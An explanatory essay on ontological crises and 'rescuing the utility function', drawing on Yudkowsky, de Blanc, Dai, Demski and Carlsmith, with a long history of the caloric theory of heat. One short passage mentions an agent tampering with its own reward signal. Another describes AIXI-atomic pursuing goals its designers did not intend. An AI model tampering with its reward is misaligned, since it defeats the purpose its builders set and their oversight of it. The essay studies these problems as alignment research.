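# Rescuing a value when the concept behind it is discredited

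## What happens to a value when its object is reduced or discredited

People's values depend on their concepts. A person who wants friends to be happy, or wants wrongdoers to answer for what they freely chose, assumes that happiness and free choice exist. Scientists sometimes find that a valued thing consists of other things that look nothing like it, or that it never existed. One answer, called rescuing the utility function, is that the person should then transfer the value to whatever comes closest to the old object in the new account of the world.

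The usual illustration is an imagined people who value warmth for its own sake. They enjoy a warm coat, but they also want the world outside the coat to be warm, much as a decent person wants friends to be happy and would not settle for falsely believing that they are. Their physicists suggest that heat is disordered molecular motion. The people imagine particles jostling one another and find that the picture never feels warm, however fast the particles move, so they reject the theory, which the physicists then prove.

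Some people are very upset to learn that heat is molecular motion. They conclude that there is no heat, only moving particles, and that the warmth of a hot bath is an illusion produced by the nerves. Others are not troubled. They reason that if heat consists of molecular motion, and the bathwater has plenty of that, then the water still has heat in it. Because picturing particles doesn't evoke any feeling in them, they make a rule of imagining warmth whenever they imagine particles in motion.

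The story comes from *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, published in 2016 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In it, he also proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y the way they felt about X. Other considerations can override this default. The proposal is advice, not a prediction of how people will react, and many people react differently.

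Probably nobody values warmth like this, as Yudkowsky admits, but heat is a good example because the connection between the two levels is easy to see. Fast molecules knock into slow ones and pass on some of their speed, which is why heat flows from hot things to cold ones. Ice melts when its molecules shake hard enough to break the bonds between them. The connection is harder to see in the cases people do care about. Happiness may be neurons firing, but nobody can tell by looking at the neurons how their firing amounts to happiness.

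### The terms

An agent here is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. An agent's *ontology* is the kinds of things that exist according to its model of the world. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists.) A small child's ontology might include people, animals, toys, food and a monster under the bed.

A *utility function* assigns each possible state of the world a number for how good the agent thinks it is. Suppose someone rates dinner with friends at 10, a quiet evening at home at 6 and an evening stuck at the office at 0. A plan with an even chance of dinner or the office is worth 5 on average, so this person should stay home. But psychologists can get people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of numbers can represent those preferences. The utility function is therefore an idealization when the agent is human.

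An agent is in an *ontological crisis* when its values refer to an ontology it no longer accepts. A child who has behaved well all December to please Santa Claus has a small one on learning that Santa doesn't exist. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives a more technical case. An artificial agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility function does too. If quantum physics then replaces the agent's classical physics, atoms are no longer fundamental or even clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not include them at all. The utility function would then depend on objects that are missing from the agent's world model.

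A *reductive discovery* is the finding that something people took as basic consists of other things, or is nothing over and above them. Children make one when they learn that a cloud, which looks solid, is a mass of water droplets. *Elimination* is the conclusion that a concept refers to nothing in the world. For example, parents tell their children that there is no monster under the bed, and chemists concluded that there is no phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies were thought to give off.

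A *successor concept* fills the role in a new theory that the old concept filled in the previous one. For example, people once thought bad air caused malaria (the word is Italian for "bad air"), so they avoided marshes at dusk. Mosquitoes carrying the parasite have since replaced bad air, both in the explanation of the fever and as the thing people fear and avoid. To *rescue* a value is to deliberately transfer it from a reduced or discredited concept to a successor.

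An agent could avoid all this by caring only about its own sensations, since a change of theory leaves those unchanged. Some designs for artificial agents do this by having the agent maximize a reward signal, but De Blanc finds the option unsatisfactory. People who build an agent want it to change something outside itself. The signal is only a stand-in for that change, and the agent might learn to tamper with it. Likewise, a drug that made the warmth-lovers feel warm in a freezing world would give them nothing they wanted.

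### A robot with nothing to collect

In 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, illustrated the problem with a story. A household robot's only job is to find and collect spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects, roughly high-school physics, and a little psychology for predicting the people and pets. Its utility function takes a list of these objects, with their shapes and colors, and returns a score. Then a prankster "upgrades" the robot by replacing this model with modern particle physics. The new model is better by any scientific standard, but it contains only particles, none of which is a coin or has a color. The utility function still requires a list of objects with shapes and colors, so the program throws an error and the robot crashes.

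The particle description still includes the coins, since a coin is a great many particles in a certain arrangement, but the robot has no rule for finding them there.

Dai claimed that people are in much the same position with regard to pain, selfhood and one another. People live by a model that divides the world into themselves, other people and inanimate matter. In that model, pain is something like a tag on a person with an amount written on it, and physics contains no such tags. Selfishness is easy when the model contains an object marked "me", but a mind whose model contained only particles would need a long and exact description of which particles it was before it could prefer its own interests to someone else's.

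Physicists don't crash, according to Dai, because nobody really makes the switch. People keep the everyday model, leave their values attached to it, and use physics for particular jobs where the everyday model predicts badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a good reason for doing so. The world is bigger than the agent, which can't follow every particle, so it has to think in terms of tables and chairs most of the time and turn to a more accurate model only when it must. This also protects the agent's values. A preference about chairs can survive an upheaval in the theory of what chairs are made of, because the preference never referred to that level. On this view, the prankster did the damage by removing the old model. If the robot had kept its household model and gained particle physics alongside it, it could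 have gone on picking up coins.

Dai did not expect the arrangement to hold indefinitely. It works while there is one mind to a body. If a person could exist in a thousand copies, or two minds could merge, the everyday model would give no settled answer about who counts as oneself or how many people are in pain, and somebody would have to decide which physical patterns pain and selfhood consist of. People already disagree about whether a fetus or a fish feels pain, and picturing a tag on a person does not settle the question. Dai also left open the possibility that there is no principled way to translate the everyday model into physics. Evolution put that model together piecemeal, and nothing guarantees that it maps onto physics in a way a thoughtful person would accept.

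### Not fundamental and not real

The Arbital essay gives the example of someone telling you that you are not wearing socks, because there are no socks, only threads woven together into the shape of a sock. This troubles nobody, because we immediately see sock-shaped threads as a sock. Socks are not fundamental, in that a complete list of the world's basic ingredients would leave them out, but that doesn't mean there are no socks. Ghosts are different. An investigator who traces the noises in a haunted house to a loose shutter has found that there was no ghost, rather than what ghosts are made of.

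The two findings are easy to confuse because "there's no heat, only molecules" has the same form as "there's no ghost, only a shutter". The despairing warmth-lovers made this mistake. They went from "nothing in basic physics is heat" to "nothing is heat", which requires the further premise that only basic things are real. If they grant that composite things are real and still despair, they must be assuming that only basic things are worth caring about, which physics could not have shown them.

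A value is in much more trouble if its object turns out not to be real than if the object turns out to consist of smaller things. Suppose a man likes to own plenty of socks. Given a complete description of the threads in his house, he could, with patience, work out how many socks it contains and apply his old preference to that number. Doing the same for pain or choice may be extremely difficult, and for the most part nobody yet knows how. But if pain and choice are real and consist of smaller things, there is something to find in a description of those things.

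A widow who values visits from her husband's ghost can also translate a physical description of her house into a count of ghosts, but the count is zero in every state of the world she still thinks possible. Her utility function doesn't crash as the robot's did, but it returns the same number whatever she does, so it gives her no reason to choose one action over another. Better physics won't help her, nor will a better translation, because the one she has is already correct. For the value to keep guiding her, she has to attach it to something else, perhaps his letters, the habit of talking to him in the evenings, or the company of people who remember him. The facts about ghosts don't determine which of these she should choose, and it is not obvious that any of them is close enough to what she wanted.

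Dai ranked the cases the other way round, with loss of faith in God as the milder one. It is the stock example of an ontological crisis in a human life, but Dai thought it a mild crisis, if it was one at all. A world of oneself, other people and inanimate matter is the believer's world without God, whereas a world of particles resembles neither. This ranking is right about how much of the model has to change, but it seems a poor measure of what happens to the values. A believer whose only aim was to please God can understand the godless world perfectly well and still have nothing left to aim for in it.

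It is often unclear whether a discovery has reduced a concept or discredited it. When told that human choices have physical causes, some people conclude that free will consists of a certain kind of physical process and others that there is no free will, though they may agree about every fact of neuroscience. Such disagreements cause much of the trouble in applying Yudkowsky's rule, because the rule covers the case where X turns out to consist of Y, and the parties disagree about whether X has turned out to consist of anything.

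### Where the proposal comes from

De Blanc coined the phrase "ontological crisis" in 2011 while at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A programmer writes an agent's goal in terms the programmer understands. An agent that can never revise its ontology is not very powerful, so the programmer will want one that can, and sooner or later the terms of the goal will no longer match the agent's ontology. De Blanc proposed a way to compute a translation between two small models but called the method ad hoc, and concluded that humans face such crises too and that somebody should find out how they manage. Dai took up the human case in a post the following year and was pessimistic about it.

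Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital essay, "Rescuing the utility function", added the advice that learning what things consist of should, by default, leave a person caring about the same things as before. The title likens this to "saving the phenomena", the old rule that a new scientific theory must still yield the observations everyone already had. Astronomers who put the Sun at the center, for example, still had to explain why it appears to rise in the morning. Yudkowsky had in mind moral responsibility, happiness, rightness, and the idea of giving people what they want when their wants conflict. The essay belongs to a larger project about what an advanced AI should aim at, namely what people would want if they knew all the facts. An AI with that aim and a better physics than ours would have to rescue our values for us, and could do it badly.

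### What the agent has to decide

"Feel about Y as you felt about X" sounds like a single step. An agent who tries to follow it faces several decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Whether to keep the value at all, or to let it go along with the concept.
2. What exactly to carry over. The warmth-lovers have a feeling about warmth, and they may also have built an explicit theory on it, for instance that a special heat fluid is what makes warm things good.
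3. Which concept in the new ontology is nearest to the old one, and by what standard of nearness.
4. What to do if several new concepts divide the old one's place between them.
5. Whether the old word still refers to anything, and whether the answer has any bearing on the value.
6. Whether the best candidate is good enough, or whether the honest verdict is that the value has no successor.
7. How to check, once the value has moved, that it is still recognizably the same value.

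## Deciding whether to rescue the value at all

A person who learns that heat is molecular motion could simply stop caring about warmth. In the Arbital essay on rescue, Yudkowsky argues against this in four steps:

1. People's emotions attach to a built-in picture of the world, and warmth is a basic ingredient of that picture.
2. Nobody had any reason to expect physics to match the picture.
3. So when someone says in despair that there is really no heat, part of what they are expressing is a judgment about what to value, and physics doesn't supply that part.
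4. The judgment is a poor one, and by default people should attach the old emotion to the new description.

Imagining a hot bath easily produces a faint pleasant feeling, but imagining tiny billiard balls knocking about does not, because people learn that picture late and never attach emotions to it. The missing feeling showed only which picture the warmth-lovers were using, but they took it as a sign that there was no warmth in the particles.

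It would also be a strange coincidence if fundamental physics had the same basic ingredients as the picture of the world that human brains use to get around. So a person who will value warmth only if it is a basic ingredient of physics will probably be disappointed in almost any universe.

The hidden judgment is that heat is worth caring about only if it is a basic part of physics. In the most sweeping of Yudkowsky's versions, this rule gives zero value to every universe whose physics differs from the built-in picture. Few people would accept the rule if they heard it stated, and it is persuasive mainly when people mistake it for a finding of physics.

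Hidden conditions of this kind are open to moral criticism. Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, describes two people who are equally devoted to their partners, except that one would stop being devoted if the partner's body mass index left a certain range. That person is a worse partner, even if the index never leaves that range. Hayward is criticizing the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that nothing matters unless there are non-natural moral facts, which cause nothing and which no experiment could detect. If there were no such facts, Hayward's partner would still have the same history, feelings and pains, and it would be a betrayal to abandon her for that reason. Hayward compares Parfit to a baseball fan who sincerely says that nothing matters if the Mets lose.

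Some conditions are reasonable. Someone who learns that a partner has been cheating for five years may reconsider what they owe that partner, and if all other people were figments of one's imagination, one could stop worrying about their welfare. These discoveries are about the people one cared for, whereas the Mets' result is not. The same distinction applies to warmth. When physicists explain heat, the bath stays as hot as before, so their explanation gives nobody a reason to stop wanting hot baths. The widow has a much better reason to stop waiting for the ghost once the investigator finds the loose shutter.

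The warmth-lovers' rule of imagining warmth alongside the particles may feel like self-deception. A similar rule for happiness would feel even more like self-deception, because the connection is harder to picture. Yudkowsky thinks the same argument holds for happiness. The connection exists even if people lack the imagination to picture it.

So far, though, the argument has only removed a bad reason for giving up warmth. It hasn't provided a reason for keeping it.

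### Three agents

Yudkowsky compares three agents who have all learned that heat is disordered molecular motion. One is confused: it still has its old feelings about warmth, doesn't know what to do with them, and wants the tension to end. Another has erased all its feelings about warmth. The third has rebound its feelings to disordered molecular motion, and cares about it as people used to care about warmth.

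Both the eraser and the rebinder are *reflectively consistent*, meaning that when they examine their own values, they want to keep them. Suppose that heating the planet would use up the harvest. The eraser rates a harvest at 1 and a warm planet at 0, while the rebinder rates them at 1 and 5. If each were offered a pill that would turn it into the other, both would refuse. The eraser foresees that after taking it, it would burn the harvest to heat the planet, a loss of 1 by its present ratings. The rebinder foresees that it would save the harvest and let the planet freeze, a loss of 4 by its present ratings.

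The confused agent wants to be consistent, but that doesn't determine which of the two consistent agents it should become. Many other agents are also consistent, including one that has come to value electricity.

The eraser finds every argument for warmth unconvincing, just as people find arguments for filling the universe with paperclips unconvincing. This doesn't help the confused agent decide, because the rebinder is just as unmoved by arguments for throwing warmth away. Neither is a neutral judge, and the confused agent has no settled principles of its own to appeal to.

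The remaining argument is an appeal to the confused agent's intuitions. Yudkowsky's version is that it doesn't seem especially sensible to end up as an agent whose utility function is zero everywhere. This alone is a weak reason to keep caring about warmth, because a person who stops still has friends, music and food, and their utility function is nowhere near zero everywhere. But if they stop because they drop any value whose object turns out to have parts, the same rule would make them drop friends and nearly everything else anyone cares about. The appeal is therefore a good argument against adopting that rule, but a much weaker one against somebody who just finds, on reflection, that warmth no longer interests them.

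People are fortunate that they can't edit their own minds. Someone who becomes convinced that the eraser is right still has the old feelings, and so can still reconsider. An agent that could rewrite itself wouldn't have that protection.

### "Should" has to be rescued too

The principle is about what people *should* do, but "should" is one of the concepts in doubt. Many people, once they hear the theory, readily agree that rightness is a basic property of the world, and that any intelligent being who knew about it would have to act on it. Physics contains no such property. So we have to rescue "should" before we can use the principle, and the argument for rescuing it seems circular because it already relies on "should".

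Yudkowsky grants that one could call this circular, but says one could equally call it self-consistent. People start with a muddled sense of "should", which favors keeping the concept over throwing it out. Later they develop a clearer concept, perhaps something like what they would want if they knew all the facts. By that standard, too, it is better to keep the concept of "better" than to abandon it.

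Self-consistency supports rescue less than it may seem to, because discarding the value is self-consistent too. Someone who has discarded "should" altogether will never conclude that they should have kept it. A principle that condemned itself would have a serious problem, but many bad principles don't condemn themselves. The argument therefore depends on the start of the loop, where a person who hasn't yet adopted any rules considers both options and finds one more attractive. Yudkowsky intends the argument to work there, on people who have not already accepted rescue.

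Some opponents do fail the test. They argue that we should discard every concept missing from physics, but "should" is itself such a concept. This defeats their argument for erasing but doesn't rule out erasing, since a person can lose interest in "should" without arguing for anything.

There may also be less to rescue than it seems. A hunter-gatherer who has never debated ethics feels that some acts are right without taking a view on whether rightness is a basic property. If the requirement that it be basic came from the theory, people can drop that requirement without losing any of the original feeling.

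Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, doesn't object to this kind of circularity. In *Consciousness as a Distributed Ponzi Scheme* (2025), he compares concepts such as agency, meaning and purpose to money. It is rational to think money is valuable just because other people expect it to be, even if no government collects taxes in it. Demski thinks the definitions and justifications of these concepts are circular in the same way. The comparison shows that circular concepts can be useful to people who already share them, but it doesn't help persuade people who don't, just as telling a hermit that everyone else wants dollars gives him no reason to want them.

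### An agent that refuses to rebind

An agent can also do neither and keep valuing exactly what it valued before, even after finding that the world almost certainly contains none of it. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes such an agent, a variant of AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical idealization of an agent with far more computing power than any real machine, and it considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs and rewards.

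Suppose someone wants AIXI to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its inputs, and there is no general way to look inside such a program and count the diamonds. Asking for pictures of diamonds would be no better, because AIXI could hold pictures up to its own webcam.

The variant, AIXI-atomic, gets around this by considering only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists imagined them before they knew about the nucleus. Carbon is a basic type of object in all of these universes, so the agent can count diamond directly. It gives each universe *h* a probability P(*h*), revises the probabilities as observations come in, and scores each action *a* by the amount of diamond D(*h*, *a*) that it would lead to:

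expected diamond from *a* = the sum, over all universes *h*, of P(*h*) × D(*h*, *a*)

It then takes the action with the highest score.

In our universe, where carbon atoms consist of smaller things, this agent would see the results of quantum experiments but couldn't consider the possibility that quantum physics is true. The simplest explanation it could consider is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. So it would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. We can't predict what it would do in practice, but it would place no value on the diamonds that its designers wanted.

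AIXI-atomic is certain that basic carbon exists, whereas the despairing warmth-lovers know that basic heat does not, but this difference does not affect behavior. Suppose an agent accepts modern physics and gives probability *q* to universes made of quarks, but assigns all of them the same value *c*. These universes add *q* × *c* to the score of every action, so they never change which action scores highest, and the agent acts just as it would if it thought quarks were impossible.

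Suppose this agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that carbon is basic. One plan would turn a mountain of soot into diamond, but only if the world is made of quarks. Another would produce a single gram of diamond, but only if carbon is basic. The agent chooses the second plan.

The widow would be in a similar position if she thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that ghosts exist, instead of no chance. If she also cared only about her husband's visits, and refused to attach that value to anything else, she ought to spend her savings on mediums.

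Some philosophers think that moral facts beyond the natural world probably don't exist, but that nothing matters without them, so they act as if the facts exist. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who opposes this "realist's wager", imagines an angel who knows the truth and offers you a deal. She will pay you a hundred dollars if the facts exist, and burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if they don't. Someone who gives the facts a 1 percent chance, and is sure that nothing matters otherwise, should value the deal at about a dollar and accept it. Carlsmith would refuse, and he hopes that people who hesitate will conclude that they never really held the view behind the wager.

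None of this shows that AIXI-atomic is irrational. It pursues basic carbon as well as anything could, and it would keep its values if it examined them. The example is useful to an agent that hasn't decided whether to rebind its values, because it shows what refusing would involve. People who expect to despair with dignity may instead end up acting for the sake of a world they don't believe in.

A commenter on the Arbital page thinks the problem is an artifact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the agent's model of the world, which the commenter considers a dead end anyway. An agent that had learned a word's meaning from experience could use the same learning process again when its understanding of physics changed. This is a fair criticism of AIXI-atomic as a guide to building a machine, and the page itself calls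 the setup unrealistic. The criticism matters less for the human case, where the question is what happens to someone who insists on the old definition, however they came by it.

### The case for nihilism

All this assumes that the confused agent could rebind its value to a new concept if it wanted to. It could for heat, because the feeling can be attached to molecular motion. In the 2012 post on the coin-collecting robot, Dai worried that there may be no principled translation for pain and selfhood.

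Dai argued that people dislike moral arbitrariness and so would reject an unprincipled translation. There might then be no acceptable translation, and the resulting angst would be legitimate. Dai thought people dismissed this kind of nihilism too quickly. Yudkowsky worried that an artificial agent in an ontological crisis might do something worse than crash, and Dai asked why anyone should be so confident that everything would turn out normal for humans.

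Dai's follow-up, *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, adds that human values have gaps even before physics is considered. When Dai tries to evaluate outcomes that involve unimaginably large numbers of people, the answer is "I don't know", and in other unfamiliar cases it may be more or less random. A faithful translation of these values would reproduce both the gaps and the randomness.

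People also make decisions in several ways at once. They follow rules and habits, or take on a role and do what an environmentalist or an academic would do. Someone who resolves to judge acts purely by their consequences tends to assume that the part of the mind that weighs consequences already contains all their real values. Dai isn't sure this assumption is safe. If a value existed only in a rule or a role, the person could lose it by switching to consequences alone, without ever deciding to drop it.

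Nobody has the translation that would refute Dai, but it seems more likely that there are too many translations than that there are none. One could write any number of definitions of pain in terms of nerve activity that all cover stubbed toes but differ on snails. Every translation may involve some arbitrary choices, but people's dislike of arbitrariness is only one of the things they care about, and it would be odd to let it override all their concern about pain. A vet with no principled way to decide which animals feel pain, for example, still gives a dog an anesthetic.

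Carlsmith also replies that nihilism doesn't imply indifference. If there are no facts about what matters, then no fact requires people to stop caring about their families. He imagines three tribes, all descended from worshippers of a god called Galumph, who guard the same style of temple. The first tribe believes that Galumph floats undetectably above the temples, and the second believes that Galumph simply is the temples. The third no longer believes in Galumph, but loves its temples and will fight for them. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to the temples of the first two tribes and burn all thousand temples of the third. If the tribes agree to count only what protects Galumph, they should accept, since the third tribe has no Galumph to lose. The third tribe reasonably objects that it never agreed to count that way.

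The second tribe has rescued its value and the third has not, but they behave almost identically, and Carlsmith suspects they disagree mainly about how to use a word. If so, for many values it matters little whether people call the outcome a rescue or nihilism. He also suspects that gloom about a meaningless universe often has more to do with depression, boredom or loneliness than with any theory of value.

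This answers only half of Dai's objection, though. The third tribe can see its temples, so it knows which physical things it cares about. Someone who loves their brother and then learns that a thousand copies of him exist may love him as much as before and still not know which physical things that love is about, or whom to visit in the hospital.

Dai conceded that despair might be premature while the question is open, which favors rescue as a default. People who keep caring about pain have a reason to keep looking for a good account of what it is and can always give up later, whereas people who have erased the concern have no reason to look and no wish to have it back. Even if the search fails, those who kept the value will have preserved it while there was still a chance of success.

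### Preferences about ordinary events

Demski objects from the opposite direction that the values may never have needed translating. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he criticizes a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and its utility function assigns a number to each configuration. If the agent values beauty and the universe consists of quarks, the utility function has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks, and every change in physical theory calls for a new detector.

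The alternative, which Demski takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, attaches values directly to events, such as the bath being hot. Agents can combine events with "and", "or" and "not", without defining them in terms of complete descriptions of the universe. The values only have to be consistent with the agent's probabilities. Suppose that "the bath is hot" has a value of 8 and a probability of 0.3, and "the bath is lukewarm" has a value of 4 and a probability of 0.1. Then the value of "the bath is hot or lukewarm" must be the average of the two values weighted by their probabilities, which is (0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 4) ÷ 0.4 = 7.

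An agent like this treats tables and quarks alike, as things it infers from experience. When it learns about molecules, it gains new events to consider, but its old preference about baths doesn't change. The averaging rule also does some of the rebinding. If the agent becomes almost certain that the bath is hot exactly when its molecules are moving fast, then "the molecules are moving fast" must have nearly the same value as "the bath is hot". The agent can't accept the physics and still be indifferent to how the molecules move unless it gives up the averaging rule or stops valuing hot baths.

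This is a strong objection to the idea that people must rewrite all their values in the language of physics, and it explains why people still enjoy dinner after learning about atoms. It doesn't help the widow, because her ghost is missing from the everyday world as well as from physics. It also doesn't solve the problem of the thousand brothers, because the framework takes "my brother is in pain" as given and doesn't settle which patients would make it true.

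A reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* agreed that it is more natural to state preferences in terms of human welfare than of quantum fields, but thought Demski had only hinted at a solution. A full one would specify the language in which the agent describes events, and how it revises the values it assigns to them as it learns. The reviewer added that agents may not need to abandon utility functions at all, and pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that reason with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. The theory's main drawback is a "monotonicity principle" under which, roughly, the agent can't regard the existence of anything, including pain, as worse than its absence. Demski later said he had made the reductive view more extreme than it needed to be.

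Demski doesn't think the problem has gone away. In *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), he asks what people should learn from a model they know is wrong, such as the school picture of electrons circling the nucleus like planets, and says progress on this would sound like progress on ontological crises. He suggests treating the wrong model as weak evidence. If it implies some claim, the learner might double the odds of that claim, say from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises its probability from two thirds to four fifths. The learner also limits the model's total influence, so that no amount of its output can outweigh everything else.

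Applied to values, this would give the confused agent an alternative to erasing and rebinding. It could treat its old picture of pain or selfhood as a source that is often right but sometimes badly wrong, and give it limited weight in deciding what to care about now. Demski admits that the formal details are rushed and that the proposal doesn't solve the whole problem. The proposal also leaves the agent to decide how far to trust the old picture, and two agents with the same feelings and the same physics could reasonably choose different limits.

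## What happened to heat and caloric

In the Arbital story, physicists go straight from the everyday idea of warmth to molecular motion. In reality, from the 1780s to about 1850, many physicists thought of heat as a fluid, which they named *caloric*. Physicists now say that heat is real and that caloric never existed. The proposal uses this change of theory as its example of a rescue, but it is also a standard example of elimination.

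### The caloric theory

By the late eighteenth century, experimenters could measure temperature and the flow of heat, but, as Fowler explains in *Early Attempts to Understand Heat*, they couldn't tell from their measurements what was flowing. Benjamin Franklin had already explained electricity as an invisible fluid. In 1787 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier proposed that heat was another.

Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, describe Lavoisier's version of the caloric theory. In this theory, caloric consists of weightless particles that repel one another and cling to ordinary matter, and its total amount never changes. It flows from hot bodies to cold ones until the two are in balance. An iron bar grows longer in the fire because the caloric entering it pushes its parts outward.

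The theory also covered melting. The chemist Joseph Black heated a block of ice and found that neither the ice nor the meltwater got warmer while the ice melted. He concluded that the added caloric had combined with the water, where it could no longer affect a thermometer, and would come out again when the water froze.

Caloric had an older rival, the theory that heat is the motion of a body's particles. At the time, this theory explained why rubbing your hands together warms them, but little else. According to Mendoza's *A Sketch for a History of Early Thermodynamics* (1961), French physicists regularly set out the two theories side by side and used the words "heat" and "caloric" interchangeably. In a joint memoir, Lavoisier and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace declined to choose between the theories and explained how to translate statements of one into the other by swapping a few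 terms.

### The speed of sound

The caloric theory's most impressive success concerned sound, which travels through air as a series of small compressions. The stiffer the air, the faster they travel. Isaac Newton assumed that the air stays at the same temperature as the sound passes. In that case, squeezing it into 1 percent less space raises its pressure by 1 percent, and the speed is

*v* = √(*p* ÷ *ρ*)

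where *p* is the pressure of the air and *ρ* its density. At the freezing point of water this gives about 280 meters per second. The true speed is about 331, so Newton's value was about 15 percent too low.

Laplace argued that the compressions happen too fast for caloric to escape. Squeezing air forces hidden caloric out into the open, as squeezing a sponge forces out water, so the air warms up and pushes back harder. To work out how much harder, Laplace and the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson assumed that the pressure and volume of a given mass of gas fix the quantity of caloric in it, *q*. For a small compression,

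change in *q* = (*C*<sub>V</sub> × *V* ÷ *R*) × change in *p* + (*C*<sub>p</sub> × *p* ÷ *R*) × change in *V*

Here *C*<sub>V</sub> is the heat that warms the gas by one degree when its volume can't change, *C*<sub>p</sub> is the heat that does so when it is free to expand, and *R* is a constant that links pressure and volume to temperature. If no caloric escapes, the change in *q* is zero, and the equation becomes

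(change in *p*) ÷ *p* = −(*C*<sub>p</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>V</sub>) × (change in *V*) ÷ *V*

For air, *C*<sub>p</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>V</sub> is about 1.4, so squeezing the air into 1 percent less space raises its pressure by 1.4 percent. The air is therefore 1.4 times as stiff as Newton assumed, and sound travels √1.4, or about 1.18, times as fast as he calculated. This raises his figure of 280 metres per second to roughly 331.

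Physicists took this as proof of the assumption about caloric. According to Mendoza, they realized only many years later that the same correction follows from any theory of heat. The calculation requires that no heat enters or leaves the air during the compression, which can be true whether heat is a fluid or a kind of motion.

The assumption also led Laplace to predict that air needs less heat to warm it by one degree when it is under higher pressure. This prediction did depend on the theory of heat, and it was false. But in 1812 Delaroche and Bérard compared air at ordinary pressure with air at about 30 percent higher pressure, and reported that the compressed air needed about 10 percent less heat, almost exactly what Laplace's formula gave. The true change over that range is negligible. Their mistaken measurement remained one of the main supports of the caloric theory for years.

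### Engines, friction and Joule

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used caloric to analyze steam engines. He thought that caloric does work as it passes from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, much as water does work by falling through a mill wheel, and that all of it reaches the condenser. He concluded, correctly, that the most work anyone can get from a given amount of heat depends on the two temperatures and not on whether the engine runs on steam or something else. In 1849 James Thomson used the same theory to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water, and experiments confirmed it.

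Carnot had begun to have doubts before his book came out. He wrote in the manuscript that his fundamental law was beyond doubt, but in the printed version that it needed new verification. In his private notes, he went on to write that heat and work are equivalent.

Mendoza shows that Count Rumford's experiments, which textbooks often credit with refuting caloric, had little effect at the time. In 1798 Rumford found that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring continued. If friction only released caloric already in the metal, the caloric should have run out. Physicists replied that a cannon contains so much caloric that the boring had removed only a negligible fraction. When Rumford weighed ice before and after it melted and found no difference, they added that caloric must weigh almost nothing.

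James Joule produced the more damaging evidence between 1843 and 1848, when he measured the work needed to produce one calorie of heat, the amount that warms a gram of water by one degree Celsius. Turning a small dynamo in a vessel of water gave 4.60 joules. Forcing water through narrow holes gave 4.25, as did rubbing solid surfaces together under water or mercury. Compressing air gave 4.60, and letting it expand again gave 4.38. The modern figure is about 4.18. If friction and compression only released stored caloric, it would be a remarkable coincidence for water, solids and air all to release nearly the same amount per joule of work.

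For a while it seemed that either Carnot or Joule had to be wrong. In 1850 the physicist Rudolf Clausius pointed out that physicists could keep Carnot's main principle and give up only the claim that no heat is lost. Suppose an ideal engine takes 100 joules of heat from a boiler at 500 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and has a condenser at 300. It turns 40 joules into work and passes the other 60 to the condenser, where Carnot would have expected all 100 to arrive.

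### What took caloric's place

On the kinetic theory, which replaced caloric, heating a gas makes its molecules move faster. In an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another at a distance,

mean kinetic energy of a molecule = (3/2)*kT*

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k*, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At 20 °C, or 293 kelvins, this comes to about 6.1 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The formula counts only the energy of molecules moving from place to place, and temperature in solids, radiation and systems of magnetic spins needs a more general account.

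Strictly, the formula explains temperature rather than heat. A teacup and a bathtub can both be at 40 °C, but the bathtub contains far more energy. Physicists now reserve "heat" for energy moving from a hotter body to a colder one, so, as Votsis and Schurz note, heat has gone from being a substance to being a process. The everyday notion of heat covers temperature, the energy in a body, and the energy moving between bodies, which the Arbital essay overlooks when it says that jiggling particles correspond "fairly exactly" to that notion.

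Physicists also replaced the total caloric in a body with more than one quantity. Clausius noticed that a body's internal energy, which includes the energy of its molecules' motion, depends only on the body's present state, as people had thought its total heat did. But Carnot had also assumed that caloric passes through an engine undiminished, which energy doesn't do because some of it leaves as work. Heat divided by temperature does pass through an ideal engine undiminished. In the example above, the boiler gives up 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 joules per kelvin, and the condenser receives 60 ÷ 300 = 0.2. Clausius named this quantity entropy in 1865. It doesn't match caloric perfectly either, because friction creates more of it. Mendoza warns against supposing that Carnot foresaw entropy, and thinks Carnot's equations came out right by coincidence.

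### Why "heat" survived and "caloric" did not

Physicists had used "heat" and "caloric" for the same phenomena, so they could have said that caloric had turned out to be molecular motion, or that there was no heat, only molecules.

Part of the explanation is that "heat" is an ordinary word, much older than the theory that heat is a fluid. A cook can complain that the oven is losing its heat without believing that theory. Chemists introduced "caloric" specifically as a name for the fluid. But words often outlive the theories they came from. Physicists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they learned to split atoms. In *The Persistence of Epistemic Objects Through Scientific Change*, Hasok Chang (2011) uses the example of phlogiston to argue that scientists have often been careless in deciding which objects to keep and which to eliminate, and that historians and philosophers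 have accepted their decisions too readily.

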